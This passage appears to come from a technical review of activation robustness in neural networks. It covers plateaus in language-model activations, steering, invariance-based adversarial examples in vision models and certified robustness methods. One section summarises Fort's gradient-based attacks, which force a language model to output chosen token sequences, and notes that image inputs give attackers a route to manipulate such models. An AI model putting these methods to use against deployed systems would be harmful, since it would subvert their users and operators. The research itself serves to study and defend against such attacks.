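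This also weakened one of Heimersheim and Mendel's results. They had found that a shift towards another real activation broke the plateau sooner than a shift towards a random one. A shift from x towards y has the direction y − x, so it partly subtracts the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this subtraction has a large effect by itself. When they removed it, real and random activations gave almost the same results. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in that finding. The existence of the plateaus doesn't depend on this comparison.

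Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the excess effect of autoencoder errors disappears with the better baseline, a slightly stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results justify. Their own experiments, on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, show that the errors are far from random. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector. When they inserted the predictable and unpredictable parts into the model separately, each increased the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Neither part seems especially harmful for its size, whereas an adversarial change would be.

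### Single features and mixtures of them

If plateaus come from error correction, a model should suppress interference but still respond when a feature really is present. It should therefore tolerate a shift along one feature's direction less well than an equally long shift spread over two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. (Their Gemma model did show plateaus, despite the earlier exception.)

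They rotated an activation a by an angle α towards a direction d:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a, and the double bars denote length. The rotation keeps the activation's length the same, so changes in length can't explain the result. The researchers applied the rotation after layer 2 and measured the median L2 distance it caused at the second-to-last layer over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance that both directions could reach on their own.

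The true features are unknown, so contrastive directions serve as candidates. Each direction is the average difference between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. The 33 directions cover 14 concepts, ten human languages and nine programming languages. Only the 318 pairs of directions that overlapped least were kept.

For each pair they measured the breaking angles α₁ and α₂ along the two directions alone, and then α for mixtures. A mixture angle φ of 0 gives only the first direction, 90 degrees gives only the second, and 45 degrees gives equal parts of both. They fitted the results with

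(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Once each direction is rescaled by its own breaking angle, an even mixture of two directions breaks the plateau at the same point as a single direction if p is 2, and needs a larger rotation if p is above 2. When both directions break at the same angle, the sine of the mixture's breaking angle is larger than that of a single direction by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This factor is about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows.

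When p = 2, the model's response has the same form as the local rankings of directions by the Jacobian or Fisher matrix. Superposition requires singling out more features than the activation has dimensions, but a formula of this form has at most one independent sensitive direction per dimension. It can't single out even two perpendicular features. If their sensitivities differ, some mixtures have more effect than the weaker feature alone at the same length, and if their sensitivities are equal, every mixture has the same effect as a single feature. With p = 4 and equal sensitivities, the formula gives 1 for a single feature and 0.5 for an even, same-length mixture.

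| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The MELBO method searches, without labels, for directions that disturb later activations as much as possible. The random differences are the strictest control because the researchers built them from 30 pairs of activations, as they did for most of the contrastive directions, but used prompts with no concept in common. The contrastive result is well separated from this control. The MELBO result is less convincing because its interval reaches almost down to 2.

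When the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. Contrastive directions also gave a p of about 2.3 in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). Changing the layers, the threshold, the measure of output change or the source of the prompts left p above 2.

A p of 2.3 is a modest effect, since an even mixture needs a shift about 5% larger than a single direction. The true effect may be larger, because a contrastive direction probably matches the model's own feature imperfectly. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But that network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so the agreement with the language models could be a coincidence.

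Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations for the plateaus, which might reflect a general robustness that training produces, or a tendency to push activations back onto a lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie. A high p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

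### Basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space around activations more directly. Starting from an activation x, they drew a full circle around the origin,

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1 and u is a perpendicular direction of length 1. They passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured two properties of the result. Norm growth is the output's length divided by the input's. Speed is how fast the output moves as θ increases. Where the speed is low, the layers bring neighbouring points closer together relative to the rest of the circle. A basin is a low-speed region with faster regions on either side.

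The team compared natural activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with artificial ones. The most realistic artificial activations had the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. The norms of natural activations usually grew moderately in each layer, while those of the artificial ones shrank in many layers. A threshold on norm growth separated them well. In each model's best layer, a randomly chosen natural activation ranked above a randomly chosen artificial one with probability 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

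As artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural ones. The researchers interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. The evidence is indirect, because two activations can grow at the same rate in different parts of activation space.

The researchers could use speed to distinguish natural from artificial activations only by comparing pairs. On a circle through two natural activations, each activation had its own basin, with a high-speed barrier between them. Two artificial activations generally shared a basin. In 128 new pairs per model, barrier height separated natural from artificial pairs with a probability, measured in the same way, of 0.938 to 0.996. The barriers resemble the boundaries between Janiak and colleagues' stable regions, but the measurement here covers only a few layers, not the final output.

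Finlayson and colleagues used steering to test whether basins affect what a model writes. Steering means adding a fixed vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. They subtracted the average layer-16 activation for English Wikipedia articles from the average for Chinese ones. Adding the difference to an English activation often made Llama 3.1 continue in Chinese. This direction passed through two basins, first one where activations led to English tokens and then one where they led to Chinese tokens.

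If steering works by moving an activation into the other basin, a vector of fixed length will sometimes fall short or overshoot. The adaptive method therefore chooses, for each token, a length that places the activation at the point of lowest speed in the new basin. The table compares the methods on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from general web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to any particular language.

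| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Not Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method did better than tuned steering on both texts, which supports the idea that the basins matter for the output. But the gains are only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points, and most of the improvement over untuned steering came from tuning a single fixed length. Some of the rest may come from a separate rule in the adaptive method, which leaves an activation alone if the only other basin lies in the opposite direction. This often happens when the output is already Chinese.

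### Changes that an attacker chooses

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) let an attacker choose the shift freely, whereas none of the experiments above searched for the smallest shift that produces a particular wrong token. The attacker picks a sequence of random tokens as the target and adds a perturbation to the activations of the first few tokens of the prompt, just after the model converts the text into activations. The attacker then uses up to 300 steps of gradient descent to adjust the perturbation, aiming to make the model output exactly the target sequence.

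The longest sequence that an attacker could force in half of the attempts followed a simple rule:

t = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker changes, f is the fraction of each activation's entries the attacker may change, and n is the number of prompts, each with its own target, on which the same perturbation must work. The constant κ depends on the model.

| Model | Entries per activation | Output tokens controlled by one activation (κ) | Entries needed per output token |
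|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |

In Pythia-1.4B, controlling 256 numbers, a randomly chosen eighth of one activation, is enough to determine about 16 output tokens. In Pythia-70M, the attack was equally strong with up to 100 ordinary tokens between the attacked token and the output, and with 2,000 it could still determine about eight tokens.

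Fort attributes the vulnerability to the attacker controlling many more dimensions than the output has. The roughly constant ratio among the Pythia models fits this explanation. The two Phi models have activations with the same number of dimensions, but their ratios differ almost twofold, so the number of dimensions can't be the only factor.

These attacks do not contradict the plateaus, partly because Fort did not limit the size of the perturbations and left size-limited attacks to future work. The successful perturbations may have gone far beyond any plateau. The scaling law gives the number of activation values an attacker needs to control, not how far the attacker has to move them.

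A model can still be vulnerable to a few shifts even if it tolerates most others of the same size. Suppose an activation has 2,048 entries, and the model registers a feature once a shift raises that feature's readout by 0.3. A shift along the feature's direction does this at a length of 0.3. A random shift typically has only 1/√2048, or about 1/45, of its length along any given direction, so it needs a length of about 13.6 to raise a particular readout that far. If the model has 20,000 features, the readout that rises most will rise by about four times the typical amount, so the first false feature appears at a length of about 3.4. The plateau is then about 11 times as wide in a random direction as along a feature. Spreading the change over many features doesn't protect the model if their effects add up. In the earlier superposition example, a hundred matched nudges raised a single readout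 by 0.5, which would also pass this threshold.

Researchers have measured smaller differences between directions. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's artificial network, shifts along feature directions left the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, and shifts along random directions left it at 5.9. In the language model, however, the most responsive directions they tried had up to about 70 times as much effect on the next-token probabilities as the least responsive. Candidate features are only guesses about where the model is sensitive, so a gradient-based search for the shortest shift that leaves a plateau might find much more sensitive directions. Heimersheim and Mendel's figure of 40 degrees therefore doesn't guarantee that every shift of that size is harmless.

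An attacker who can only type text has far fewer possible inputs to choose from than one who can change activations directly. In Pythia-70M, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to force one output token, whereas changing a single activation could force 24. But as Fort points out, models that accept images often insert them among the text as activations. An attacker who can alter the pixels can therefore make small, deliberate changes to what the language model receives.

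## Networks that ignore changes they should notice

Ignoring a change to the input is useful only if the change doesn't affect the correct label. Suppose someone edits a picture of a 3 until it shows a 5, and the network still outputs 3. Any shift in the activations left the prediction unchanged, so the prediction is now wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example.

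Let o(x) be the true class of a picture x, and let G(x) be something the network computes from it, such as a layer's activation, the logits or the predicted class. A picture x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example for x if

G(x′) = G(x) but o(x′) ≠ o(x)

A network is excessively invariant if such pictures are easy to find. If G is only the predicted class, the definition must limit the size of the change. Otherwise, any picture of a dog that the network classifies as a cat would be an invariance-based example for every correctly classified picture of a cat.

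*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses an artificial task to show that ignoring part of the input can make a network both too sensitive and too invariant. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres around the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3. The task is to identify which sphere the point is on. The classifier computes the point's distance from the origin but leaves out the last ten coordinates. In a typical point these make up 2% of the squared length, so the classifier computes a distance of about 0.99 or 1.29, and a threshold near 1.14 separates almost all points correctly.

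An attacker can start from a point on the inner sphere, leave the first 490 coordinates unchanged and raise the length of the other ten, which the classifier ignores, from about 0.14 to 0.84. The point is then on the outer sphere, but the classifier still assigns it to the inner one. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the 490 coordinates and enlarge the ten, so that the point stays on the outer sphere while the prediction changes. Both attacks end at points on the outer sphere with unusually large values in the ten ignored coordinates. The error counts as too much invariance if the attacker started on the inner sphere, and as too much sensitivity if the attacker started on the outer one.

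### Joining one picture's logits to another's leftovers

In most networks it is hard to tell what the classifier ignores, because the layers discard information along the way. For the 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues built the fully invertible RevNet, which discards nothing before the final decision. It uses only reversible steps, so it outputs as many numbers as the picture contains, and running it backwards restores the picture exactly. One output per class serves as a logit, and the remaining outputs play no part in the classification. With a 784-pixel digit and ten classes, 774 outputs would be left over.

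The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18, two widely used designs.

If F is the network, s the logits and n the leftovers, then F(x) = (s, n). The researchers combined two pictures as follows:

1. Run the network on picture A and keep its logits, s_A.
2. Run it on picture B and keep its leftovers, n_B.
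3. Run the network backwards on the combination, x′ = F⁻¹(s_A, n_B).

The image x′ looks like B but is constructed to have exactly the same logits as A, so the network assigns x′ and A the same class probabilities. On both handwritten digits and ImageNet, the researchers could make images that combined almost any visible content with any set of logits.

Many pictures must share the same logits, because a thousand numbers cannot specify a whole photograph (a linear layer has a null space for the same reason). The experiment shows that the visible content of a picture, including its class, can change without affecting the logits. On digits, a new classifier trained only on the leftovers, meaning the network's outputs other than the logits, had a test error of 0.34%, slightly below the 0.39% of the logits. The network's output therefore contained the class twice. The two copies match in ordinary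 pictures, so we can't tell from test accuracy which one determines what a person sees. When the swap makes the copies differ, a person sees the class encoded in the leftovers.

Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152, using gradient descent to adjust one picture until its logits nearly matched another's. Again, the two pictures looked different despite having similar logits. This is weaker evidence of a separate problem, because the procedure is an adversarial attack aimed at all the logits at once. It produces a familiar kind of adversarial example, presented as two different pictures with similar logits rather than as a small change to one picture that alters its logits.

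### Training the leftovers to contain no class

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards the logits for predicting the class. Once a few clues are enough for that, the network gains nothing by including the others. The researchers' alternative, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the leftovers:

loss = −log p(y | s) + log q(y | n)

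Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y, and q is the probability the second classifier assigns to it. Training adjusts the second classifier to raise q and the network to lower the whole loss. The network must therefore predict the class from the logits and make the leftovers useless for predicting it. A further term pushes the leftovers towards independent bell-shaped distributions.

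The paper proves that this works if the leftovers contain no information about the class in the training data and a change in the data doesn't make them informative, either alone or combined with the logits. In that case, the logits contain all the information about the class that the changed pictures offer.

The new loss left the test error on digits practically unchanged at 0.38%. Blending in another picture's leftovers now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The error of a classifier trained on the leftovers rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. But guessing would give an error of about 90%, so the leftovers still contained a lot of information about the class, and the theorem's first condition did not hold.

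The researchers then added a clue to the training digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge revealed the class. In the other, each class had its own background texture. All the networks made almost no errors while the clue was present. At test time, the researchers removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random.

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
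|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's largest reported improvements, about 38 and 28 percentage points, are relative to the ResNet. Relative to the same invertible network trained with the old loss, the improvements are 22 and 14 points. The new loss helps, but the network trained with it still misclassified a third of the digits after one pixel was removed, and the researchers tested it only on digits.

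### When robustness requires a mistake

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer for every permitted change to a picture. This is a problem if one of those changes alters the true class. Let f(x) be the predicted class, and suppose that some picture x′ satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and o(x′) ≠ o(x)

If a network gives the same label to every picture within a distance ε of a picture x, and one of those pictures, x′, belongs to a different class from x, then the network must be wrong about at least one of the two. If it classifies x correctly, it misclassifies x′. This mistake doesn't lower robust accuracy, which compares the prediction for x′ with the correct label of x.

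*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extends the 2019 paper by the same five researchers. It uses MNIST because that was the only image collection on which networks had become robust to large changes. The 2019 paper illustrates the danger with a network that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so this step erases nearly any change of 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and makes the network very robust. But changes of the same size are enough to draw grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4. The first step erases those strokes, so the network still classifies the image as a 1 when a person would read it as a 4.

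To make such images automatically, the researchers did not need access to any classifier:

1. Take a test digit and the training digits of other classes. Rotate, shift, shear and resize these slightly, and find one that lies close to the test digit.
2. For an L-infinity budget, move every pixel of the test digit towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4.
3. For a limit on the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm), group the large differences into regions, and copy only the regions needed to make the new digit convincing. The median was 25 changed pixels out of 784.

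One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same kinds of limits. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits.

| Kind of change | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues describe these as images on which at least 70% of people agreed on the new label. The 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 out of 100 by that rule for the first two rows, so the table probably includes some images for which the new label was the most common answer but fell short of 70%.

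The next table covers only the automatic L-infinity images that people relabelled. It compares robust accuracy in the usual sense with how often each network gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a defence that includes the black-and-white step.

| Network | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
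| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

These percentages come from only 21 and 37 images, and they depend on which ordinary network is the baseline. The baseline in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the relabelled images at 0.3, no better than the robust networks. A better-controlled test used one architecture and varied only the training budget. As the budget rose from 0 to 0.4, robust accuracy increased and agreement with people fell.

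A network with a mathematical guarantee failed in the same way. Its designers proved that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically generated images with changes of up to 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

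Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can become so robust without losing ordinary accuracy. It relies on what they call overly robust features, the counterpart of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust ones. Suppose the true class is the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the class in about 95% of a tidied-up dataset. An attacker who can change either number by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A network that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of about 95%, although it ignores the number that defines the class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be an overly robust feature, since it helps to identify 8s and survives changes of 0.4.

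Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training makes such shortcuts less useful. This improved the networks' agreement with people, but networks trained this way at large budgets still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### Images that match inside the network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested photographs without limiting the size of the change. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activation as a natural image at a chosen layer. To make one, they started with random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to reduce the distance between its activation and the natural image's, relative to the length of the natural image's activation. They kept the result only if its activation matched much better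 than chance and the network gave it the same class as the natural image. People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories for it.

For ten networks with ordinary training, people usually recognised metamers from the early layers, but they did hardly better than guessing with metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

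Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance-based adversarial example requires the changed image to belong to another class. Most of these images don't meet it, because noise doesn't belong to any other class. But they show that a network's late activations can stay almost the same when everything a person would use to identify the object is gone.

Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every vision network tested, though those from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural pictures. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. The correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73 across 26 vision networks, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks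 it was 0.31, which is not statistically significant.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the invariance is specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. It matched images to the late layers of several networks at once, and some of the resulting images looked natural.

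Metamers only have to match a reference image's activations, so they don't show how much an image can change before the network responds. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference at one layer while roughly preserving the logit for its class. People recognised images generated with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those generated with an ordinary one, but this advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference at a deeper layer. The adversarial training used an L2 budget, and other networks' responses suggest that L-infinity training avoids the decline.

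Adversarial training therefore seems to make invariance more human-like in photographs and less so in MNIST. The two findings are compatible, as Tramèr and colleagues point out about similar earlier work, because they concern different kinds of invariance. A metamer must match a whole activation but may lie any distance from the original, whereas the altered digits must stay within a fixed distance and only keep the same predicted class. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns, so an image probably needs more visible structure to match its activations. But it also rewards the network for giving the same answer to every image within the fixed distance, even when the visible structure changes.

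### The choice of distance and budget

Robustness and correctness conflict only if a change within the budget can turn an image into one of another class. MNIST researchers allow changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. One could therefore object that a better choice of budget or distance measure would remove the conflict.

The problem is rarer with a smaller budget. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 pictures, out of 10,000, that fooled their best network when attacked at 8/255. They judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, or about 3% of the whole test set, most of the human raters chose the same new class as the network. The benchmark counts the network's answer as an error, so a network could get a perfect score only by ignoring changes that people see. Leaving out the 727 pictures raises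 their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. These figures are rough because the raters were three members of the research team and GPT-4.

Choosing a better distance is harder. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They also added barely visible random noise to the original photograph, with the same L2 length as the first change. Any L2 limit that allows one of these changes therefore allows the other. An ideal distance would place every picture nearer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the nearest.

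The objection also doesn't apply to the swapped leftovers or the metamers, since neither experiment used a budget. On MNIST, a cautious budget did not fully prevent excessive invariance. Even networks trained with a budget of 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on digits altered by larger amounts, although robustness hardly extended past the training budget.

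## Proofs that no small change alters the class, and detectors that read activations

If every activation shift that an attacker can cause is too short to reach a class boundary, nobody needs to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Researchers call a proof of this for one picture a certificate, and the distance it covers the certified radius. A certificate guarantees that the class stays the same but not that it is correct, which is why the certified MNIST network could disagree with people.

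Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy because a proof method can fail to prove robustness that exists. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Lipschitz constants

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how far its logits can move when the picture changes. If F(x) is the list of logits for a picture x, then L is the smallest number for which

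‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of pictures, with both lengths in the L2 norm.

The certificate follows from the formula for the shortest flipping distance. At the logits, the weight difference between two classes is 1 for one class, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, so its length is √2. The logits therefore have to move by at least margin / √2 before the runner-up can overtake the predicted class, and every other class has at least as far to go. Changing the picture by a distance d moves the logits by at most L · d, so the class can't change as long as

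d < margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 2, the certified radius is 1.41 if L is 1 and 0.14 if L is 10. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that once L is known, the certificate takes only one run of the network. The calculation assumes the whole shift points in the most harmful direction, so a network can be far more robust than its certificate shows.

For an ordinary network, the easiest limit on L to obtain is the product of the layers' stretch factors, which is about 790,000 for AlexNet. Even with a margin of 10, that gives a radius of about 0.000009. A single step of 1/255 in one colour value of one pixel is more than 400 times as large.

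Researchers therefore build networks in which L is at most 1. They usually make each layer's table of weights orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths. The product is too pessimistic mainly because different layers stretch different directions, and orthogonal layers don't stretch any. ReLUs would still shrink many changes, so some designs replace them with steps that preserve more of a change's length. For example, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take the absolute value of some entries and leave the others alone. They also replace convolutions with a step that moves some of the numbers to neighbouring locations. They proved that, on a single channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if it moves the numbers in this way, possibly also changing their sign.

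A small L doesn't guarantee a large radius, because halving the last layer's weights and constants halves both L and the margin and leaves the radius unchanged. Training therefore has to enlarge the margin while L stays fixed, for example by adding a penalty whenever the margin for the correct class is below √2 · L · ε.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 had a margin of only about 0.34, but a certified radius of 0.24.

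The method doesn't yet work well for transformers. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The software that calculates certificates can also contain errors. A common procedure for estimating a layer's stretch factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. In one demonstration of such flaws, a program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an L2 budget of 1.58, although attacks within that budget succeeded.

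### Interval bounds

For L-infinity budgets, many researchers use interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each pixel value, from ε below the original to ε above it, and computes a range for every number in each later layer. A weighted sum is highest when inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the bottom, and lowest in the opposite case. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

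In one example, two pixels have the values 0.6 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.1. One neuron subtracts the second value from the first. Another adds the two and subtracts 1.1.

| Neuron | Sum for the original | Range of the sum | Range after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Second | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Suppose the margin is the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 0.05. For the original picture it is 0.25. The lowest value that the ranges allow is 0 − 0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the method can't certify the picture, but the margin never actually falls below 0.05. The first neuron outputs 0 only when both pixel values are 0.5, and the second outputs 0.1 only when they are 0.7 and 0.5. No picture meets both conditions, but the method computes each neuron's range separately and doesn't track which values can occur together. The resulting underestimate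 of the margin usually grows with every layer.

More exact methods split the problem into cases, such as whether a particular ReLU is on or off, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried one on several adversarially trained networks. For each network, it failed to certify any of the first ten pictures within a limit of 1,000 seconds, though the networks may well be robust on many of them.

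They solve this by training a second network of the same design with two goals. On attacked pictures, it should give the same probabilities as the adversarially trained network gives on the originals. It should also favour the correct class even in the worst case that its interval bounds allow. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Network and budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
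|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Second network, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Second network, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The second network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%, so a better proof or attack could move either bound by at most 0.9 percentage points. In exchange, the network loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Surprisingly, training on tighter bounds gives worse results than training on these crude intervals. One explanation that Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

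### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates without looking inside the network. They build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and outputs the most common answer.

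Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the second most common. The class that g outputs can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

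To see why this works, suppose that there are only two classes. Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ, so the vote can't swing suddenly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote falls fastest when f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The winning class's share is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, this share falls from 90% to 75% at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64. Because a classifier can have such a boundary, no method that uses only pA and pB can certify a larger radius. Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constant. Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the vote changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is.

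The guarantee covers only g, not f, and g averages over noise much larger than the attack. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example.

The probabilities must be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, usually 99.9%. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same answer, pA could still be as low as 0.9993, which gives a radius of at most 3.2σ. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which hides more of the picture. They can also need more samples. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 per ImageNet picture. At that rate, according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 pictures of a standard ImageNet test set takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

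Newer versions clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The cleaned picture can differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that causes the diffusion model and classifier to make an error, and train the classifier on the results.

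### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table lists some of the highest recent results. SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, still does better at 8/255 than the interval method of Melis and colleagues. The other Lipschitz results come from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Pictures | Budget | Method | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy |
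|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 (36/255) | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 (108/255) | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
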